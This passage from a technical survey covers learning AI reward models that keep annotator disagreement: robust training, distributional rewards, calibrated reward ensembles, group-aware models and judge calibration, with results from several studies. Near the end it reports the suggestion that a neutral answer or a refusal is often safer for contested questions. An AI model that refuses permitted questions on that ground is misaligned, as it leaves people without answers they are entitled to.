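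In a small simulated world with safe and risky actions, the method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and reduced rule violations by 73% when the environment became more random. In a test with a small language model on HH, a simplified version left accuracy at 58%, but the confidence interval of roughly 48% to 67% is too wide to rule out a modest gain or loss.

### Can anyone know the right radius?

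All the guarantees depend on the deployment distribution lying in the ambiguity set, and training data alone can't establish that. Suppose two companies have the same training data, but only the first company's future users resemble its annotators. Any rule that sets the radius of the ambiguity set from this data alone must give both companies the same radius, although the first needs none and the second may need a large one. Validating on held-out training data doesn't help, because that data contains no shift either.

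Jian and Yang chose their radii by average accuracy on unshifted validation data, and they acknowledge that there is still no principled rule for choosing them. The shift in group shares they tested has a total variation distance of 0.32, but the largest group radius they tried was 0.2. The tested distribution was therefore outside every ambiguity set they considered for group shares, so the guarantee can't explain the improvement on that test.

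A defender of worst-case training can reply that a model doesn't fail suddenly when the shift in preferences exceeds the range it was trained for. Suppose 80% of training labels favour A and the developer trains for a fall of up to 20 points in this share. The robust model then learns to predict a 60% preference for A. The table compares its average loss with an ordinary model's for different shares in deployment.

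| Share that prefers A in deployment | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | **0.36** | 0.55 |
| 80% | **0.50** | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.78 | **0.67** |
| 40% | 1.05 | **0.75** |

The robust model has lower loss whenever the share falls below about 71%, including at 40%, which is outside the set. So the radius doesn't have to be exactly right. But at 40%, both models still prefer A, which most people now reject. Worst-case training can make a model less sure of the old majority's choice but can't teach it a preference that hasn't yet appeared in the data.

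The smaller margin does make the model's answers more varied. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ordinary model gives B about once in a million answers, and the robust model gives it 1.7% of the time. The 60% of people who now prefer B would still rarely see it.

Another reply is that worst-case training is worth using as a regulariser, a way to prevent overfitting, even if its guarantee never applies. TPO's gains when there is no shift support this. But worst-case training should then be compared with simpler regularisers. Xu and colleagues compared their methods with DPO stopped early, and most benchmark differences were small, except the one for instruction following. None of the main comparisons in these papers includes label smoothing, which has almost the same effect as TPO's flip penalty and needs no adversary.

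The most practical way to set the radius is to use information from outside the training data. A survey of 1,000 users estimates a group's share to within about 3 points, which is precise enough to set a group radius. For preferences, a developer could measure how much earlier annotator pools differed on the same comparisons. For example, the 9.2% reversal rate between MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers might suggest a flip radius of about 0.1 and a maximum margin of 2.2. The reversal rate is a rough guide, because random error could explain much of it and future users may differ from both pools.

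Fresh labels from deployment would give a better estimate of a preference shift, which weakens the case for worst-case training. Once a developer knows that about 60% of users prefer A on a certain kind of comparison, training on that share makes more sense than guarding against every share from 40% to 80%. Worst-case training is therefore most useful before launch, or when a group is too small or hard to reach to provide enough labels.

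## Can a model keep the disagreement instead of averaging it?

Worst-case training can make a model less sure of the majority's choice, but the model still gives each response one score for everyone. Other methods have the model learn a distribution of scores for each response, a set of reward functions that rank responses differently, or a separate prediction for each annotator or group. All of these can represent a 60–40 split without averaging it into one score. They differ in the labels they need and in what a developer can do when the users change.

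### A distribution of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning (DPL) in 2023 to detect hidden context, such as the annotator's identity. In one version, the reward model gives each response $a$ a mean score $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, and treats people's scores as normally distributed. The probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is then

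$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns a number into a probability, much as the logistic function does. A categorical version instead learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

DPL can work with one label per comparison because a divisive response leaves a pattern across many comparisons. Suppose a weak response has a mean of −1 and a strong one a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. An uncontroversial response with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation beats the weak one 99% of the time and loses to the strong one 99% of the time. For a divisive response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, both figures are 69%. Bradley-Terry scores can't fit that pattern, because scores that match both 69% figures predict that the strong response beats the weak one 83% of the time,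 when it almost always does.

To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, the researchers use

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]},$$

the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. A value of 1 means that everyone gives a response the same score, and lower values mean more hidden context.

The test used the HH dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model was not given the criterion for each pair. The last column of the table shows how often an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak above a safe one. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer.

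| Training labels | $r^2$, normal version | $r^2$, categorical version | Harmful answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% |

Both versions detected the mixture, since each had its lowest $r^2$ on the combined labels. But an $r^2$ value means little in isolation, because 0.53 is both the normal version's value for the combined labels and the categorical version's value for harmlessness labels alone.

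The learned distributions can also be used to rank answers more cautiously, by the 1st percentile of each answer's scores instead of the mean. With the categorical version, this reduced the share of jailbreak prompts on which the harmful answer ranked higher, from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

Differences in taste and careless labels both increase $\sigma$, so DPL does not separate taste from error. It also treats the scores of two responses as independent. Suppose half of people like long answers and half dislike them, so that the scores of two long answers each have a standard deviation of 2. If one answer's mean is 0.5 points higher, the formula predicts that only 57% of people prefer it. But a person's taste for length raises or lowers both scores together, so nearly everyone might prefer the answer with the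 higher mean.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent ratings split evenly between 0 and 4. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) remove this restriction in *Diffusion Reward Models* by using diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. During training, the method adds random noise to a recorded rating, and a small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy rating and a language model's encoding of the text. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps to produce one possible rating. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have any number of peaks.

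The researchers compared these distributions with HelpSteer2's repeated ratings, which they put on a scale from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart for 43% of responses. As a baseline, they predicted the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every response. For helpfulness, the diffusion model was closer than the baseline to people's ratings on all three measures of distance, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.80 compared with the baseline's 1.03. For correctness, it was closer on Wasserstein distance but further away on the other two measures.

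The diffusion model predicted separate peaks for 55.5% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart and for 37.6% of the others. Ratings were that far apart for 53% of the responses with separate predicted peaks, compared with 43% of all responses, so the peaks are weak evidence of disagreement about an individual response. The check also didn't test other models trained to predict a distribution, such as DPL, so it doesn't show that the more flexible method is necessary. On standard benchmarks, the diffusion model averaged 66.2, and a separately trained model that predicts a mean and a variance averaged 66.1.

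### A set of reward functions

A distribution for each response doesn't record which opinions go together. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead learn $k$ reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to one. Each function ranks all responses consistently, as one person might. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the functions that favour a response equals the share of annotators who do:

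$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] = p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For instance, three functions with equal weights reproduce the circular preferences that no single score can fit. In practice, the researchers allow an average squared difference of up to $\varepsilon$ between the two sides.

They prove that a small ensemble of reward functions is enough, with a size proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ however many people or prompts there are. Opinion polls work for a similar reason. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and give each one's own reward function equal weight, the expected squared error on a pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one such sample does at least as well as the average, so some set of 25 functions has a mean squared error of at most 0.01, or about 10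 percentage points on a typical pair.

The theorem shows that a small set exists but not how to find it. The paper proves that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when every share is known. This means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large problems.

Halpern and colleagues therefore build an approximate set one function at a time. The first reward model learns the observed shares directly, so it needs several annotators per comparison but not their identities. Each later model learns the difference between the observed shares and those the current set gives, and the procedure then readjusts all the weights. They trained eight Llama models this way on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, TL;DR and PersonalLLM, which uses scores from models instead of human judgements. On every dataset, two to four models were enough to get a lower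 error on new prompts than any single reward function could, and the gains tapered off at around six.

That comparison is less demanding than it sounds because it treats a single reward function as giving its whole weight to one response. On a pair that annotators split 60–40, the function's squared error is therefore at least $0.4^2 = 0.16$, while a Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% would have no error. So the results don't show that a set of reward functions predicts shares better than one well-calibrated model. The advantage of a set is that a developer can train a separate language model on each function, and some of these models will answer as the 40% prefer.

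Some functions in a set might represent extreme views. The researchers prove that a developer can remove those that disagree with the population unusually often without losing much calibration. This guarantee is useful only if people mostly agree. In MultiPref, the average majority was 63%, so even the best function disagrees with a random annotator about 37% of the time. With an error of 0.01, the lowest threshold for removal would be a disagreement rate of $2 \times 0.37 + 3 \times 0.1 = 1.04$, which no function can reach.

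Different sets can also fit the same shares. Suppose half of people rank A over B over C over D, and half rank B over A over D over C. Every pairwise share would be the same if the two halves instead ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In the first population, people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. Halpern and colleagues don't try to recover the real groups, because pairwise shares aren't enough to identify them.

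### A model that knows who is judging

If a dataset records who gave each label, the model can use the annotator or the annotator's group as an input. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) does this for judgements of whether a social media post is toxic. A shared network encodes the post, then the model adds one learned component for the annotator's group and another for the group the post is about. With ten groups of each kind, this takes 20 components instead of the 100 needed to give each combination its own. Some combinations make up only about 1% of the data, so a component trained on one of them alone would be unreliable.

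*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* also learns a vector for each annotator. *PAFO* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It trains one reward model on everyone's labels, which tends to teach it the majority's preferences, and then continues training it on a minority group's labels.

Modelling individuals helps only if the differences between them persist. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who judged how pairs of sentences were logically related and explained each judgement. A classifier given a single judgement and its explanation identified which of the four people wrote it 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. The differences were therefore stable, but it took many annotations per person to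 detect them reliably. The classifier may have relied partly on writing style, and four people are too few to show how common such stability is.

### Predicting a new population without new labels

Knowing each group's preferences is most useful when the mixture of groups changes. If a model predicts the probability $p_g$ for each group $g$, and the groups' shares in deployment are $\beta_g$, the prediction for the new population is

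$$p_{\text{new}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_g \beta_g\, p_g(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

In the earlier example of group shift, groups 1 and 2 preferred response A in 80% and 30% of cases, and a pooled model learned a 65% preference for A. When the groups' shares become 40% and 60%, a model with separate groups correctly predicts $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 50\%$, without new labels or retraining.

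This works only under three conditions. First, the developer must be able to identify the groups in the training data, and the data must include labels from every group that will matter in deployment. Second, each group's preferences must stay the same. If group 2's preference for A falls from 30% to 20%, the true overall preference for A becomes 44%, but the prediction is still 50%. Third, the developer must know the new proportions. Overestimating group 2's share by 10 points makes the prediction 5 points too low, because the groups' preferences are 50 points apart.

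The right proportions may also depend on the prompt. Suppose pensioners make up 60% of users, and 10% of their questions are about pensions, compared with 1% of everyone else's. Pensioners then ask 94% of the pension questions. If the aim is to suit the people who ask, pensioners' preferences should get 94% of the weight on those questions.

As with weighted calibration labels, reweighting loses precision if a group supplied few labels. If the new proportions are unknown, the developer has to use worst-case weights or rely on guarantees that hold within every group.

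Gupta and colleagues let the developer set the groups' weights when the model makes a prediction. They do this mainly to give priority to the people a post targets, but the developer could also set the weights to match a new population of users.

Anonymous labels don't allow this kind of reweighting, because giving some comparisons more weight than others doesn't change how the votes on each comparison divide. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction formally, separating the preferences a model can learn when the developer may weight individuals differently on each query from those it can learn when everyone counts equally.

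Keeping the reward functions in a pairwise calibrated set and fitting only their weights to a few labels from new users can fail, because the set may contain the wrong functions. Suppose two equal-sized groups rank the responses A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C, while the learned functions rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. With equal weights, the set matches the original population's pairwise preferences exactly. If everyone in deployment belongs to the first group, they all prefer A to B and C to D. No choice of weights can reproduce this, because the only function that puts A above B also puts D above C.

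### Is it enough to adjust an existing model?

A model already trained on majority votes may not need retraining. Temperature scaling divides the model's output scores by a single number fitted to held-out data. Dividing by 3, for example, turns a score difference of 3 into 1 and a 95% prediction into 73%. A more flexible adjustment can fit several numbers to the observed shares of annotators who chose each option.

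Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, compared these options on 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators had graded for the severity of cyberbullying. All five gave the same grade to only 4.1% of the comments. Of two models with the same architecture and training texts, one learned the majority label and the other learned the share of annotators who chose each grade. The table shows how far each step closed the gap between the unadjusted majority model and the best achievable score. Even that score falls short of a perfect match, because five labels are only a sample of what people think. The researchers repeated the comparison on datasets about irony and abuse.

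| Method | Cyberbullying | Irony | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority training, then temperature scaling | 50% | 63% | 27% |
| Majority training, then an adjustment fitted to shares | 67% | 63% | 22% |
| Training on shares | 70% | 67% | 32% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from making an overconfident model less confident. Training on the shares added 3 to 5 points over the better adjustment on each dataset, and on cyberbullying this small gain appeared with every random seed.

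However, a model that fits better on average may still be unable to tell which comments divide people. When the researchers ranked comments by a model's uncertainty, a contested comment came above a clear one only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adjusting the model didn't improve the ranking.

A better fit also didn't make the model equally good for different groups. In the irony dataset, the majority verdicts of men and women differed on 26% of items. Training on shares matched both groups slightly better than adjusting the majority model, but the fit was still worse for women than for men by the same amount. One shared model gives the same prediction for both groups, so it can't represent a difference between them.

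*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, found a larger benefit from training. The researchers trained LLM judges to state what share of a target population would prefer a response. If a comparison has a single label $y$, equal to 1 or 0, a judge that states the probability $q$ earns a reward of $1-(q-y)^2$. When 60% of people prefer the response, stating 60% lowers the reward by 0.24 on average, while stating 100% lowers it by 0.40. The judge therefore does best by stating the true share, even though it sees only one label per comparison. The table shows the mean squared error of the stated shares.

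| Method | Gemma judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised training on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one label each | **0.076** | **0.089** |

Reinforcement learning also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. The Qwen judge kept its verdict after a swap in 90% of cases, up from 65%. But for Gemma, temperature scaling, a simple adjustment, beat supervised training on shares. The two kinds of training also used different numbers of prompts, so we can't tell whether the algorithm or the variety of prompts made the difference.

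These results are weaker evidence than Bisharat and colleagues' on whether training on shares is worthwhile. The main comparison includes no judge trained on majority labels from the same prompts, so some of the gain may come from training on the task at all, rather than from training on shares. The labels also came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, rather than from people. In a separate test with human labels, the Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but that test didn't measure how well it predicts the way people divide.

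A developer who wants accurate shares across a dataset can sensibly start by adjusting the existing model, which takes little effort and may be enough. The evidence doesn't support relying on that adjustment to find contested items or represent particular groups.

### Few labels and preserved mistakes

Most preference datasets have only one label per comparison, but this is less of an obstacle to training than it might seem. Li and colleagues' best judge was trained on single labels, and Bisharat and colleagues' adjustment worked equally well with one label per comment as with five. Both methods can combine information from many items.

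Checking the predictions for individual comparisons is harder. If people split 60–40 and four of them label a comparison, even a perfect prediction has an average squared error of 0.06 against the observed share. Halpern and colleagues prove that this extra error is the same for every set of reward functions, so it doesn't change which set looks best on average. But the error makes it hard to tell how close the best set is to people's real preferences.

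A more serious objection is that a model trained to reproduce disagreement also reproduces mistakes. If 40% of annotators choose an answer with the wrong dosage, a pairwise calibrated set will give 40% of its weight to functions that favour that answer. A developer who picks a function at random for each user, in proportion to the weights, could give the wrong dosage to four users in ten. Averaging would at least let the majority outvote the annotators who were wrong.

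Bisharat and colleagues keep the labels of annotators who seem unreliable, because filtering them would impose a view about whose judgements are valid. This is reasonable when annotators are rating how severe an insult is, but much harder to defend when they are judging whether a dosage is correct. That difference is another reason to ask annotators about accuracy separately from overall preference.

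### Choosing what to answer

Even if a model represents the disagreement perfectly, a chatbot usually has to give one answer. In the earlier population, 60% rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A. Two reward functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 represent this exactly, but there are still several ways to choose the answer.

As before, following the larger group gives A and the Borda count gives B. A developer could also pick one of the two functions at random for each answer, in proportion to their weights. The smaller group would then get its favourite 40% of the time instead of never, but on average only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of people would get their favourite, compared with 60% if the model always answered A.

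DPL's cautious ranking judges each response by the lowest 1% of its scores, which lets a group of little more than 1% of people veto any response they strongly dislike. Such a veto makes sense for dangerous instructions but much less for style. Wang and colleagues tested a milder penalty, which subtracts 0.4 standard deviations from the mean score. It improved the selection of responses by less than 0.4 percentage points on every benchmark they reported.

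Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers side by side or letting them pick the model that suits them. For highly contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the spread of opinion.

A developer who knows only a user's group could give the answer that most of the group prefers, but this may not suit the individual. In the group shift example, 70% of group 2 prefer B to A, so if everyone in the group got B, 30% would still get the answer they like less.
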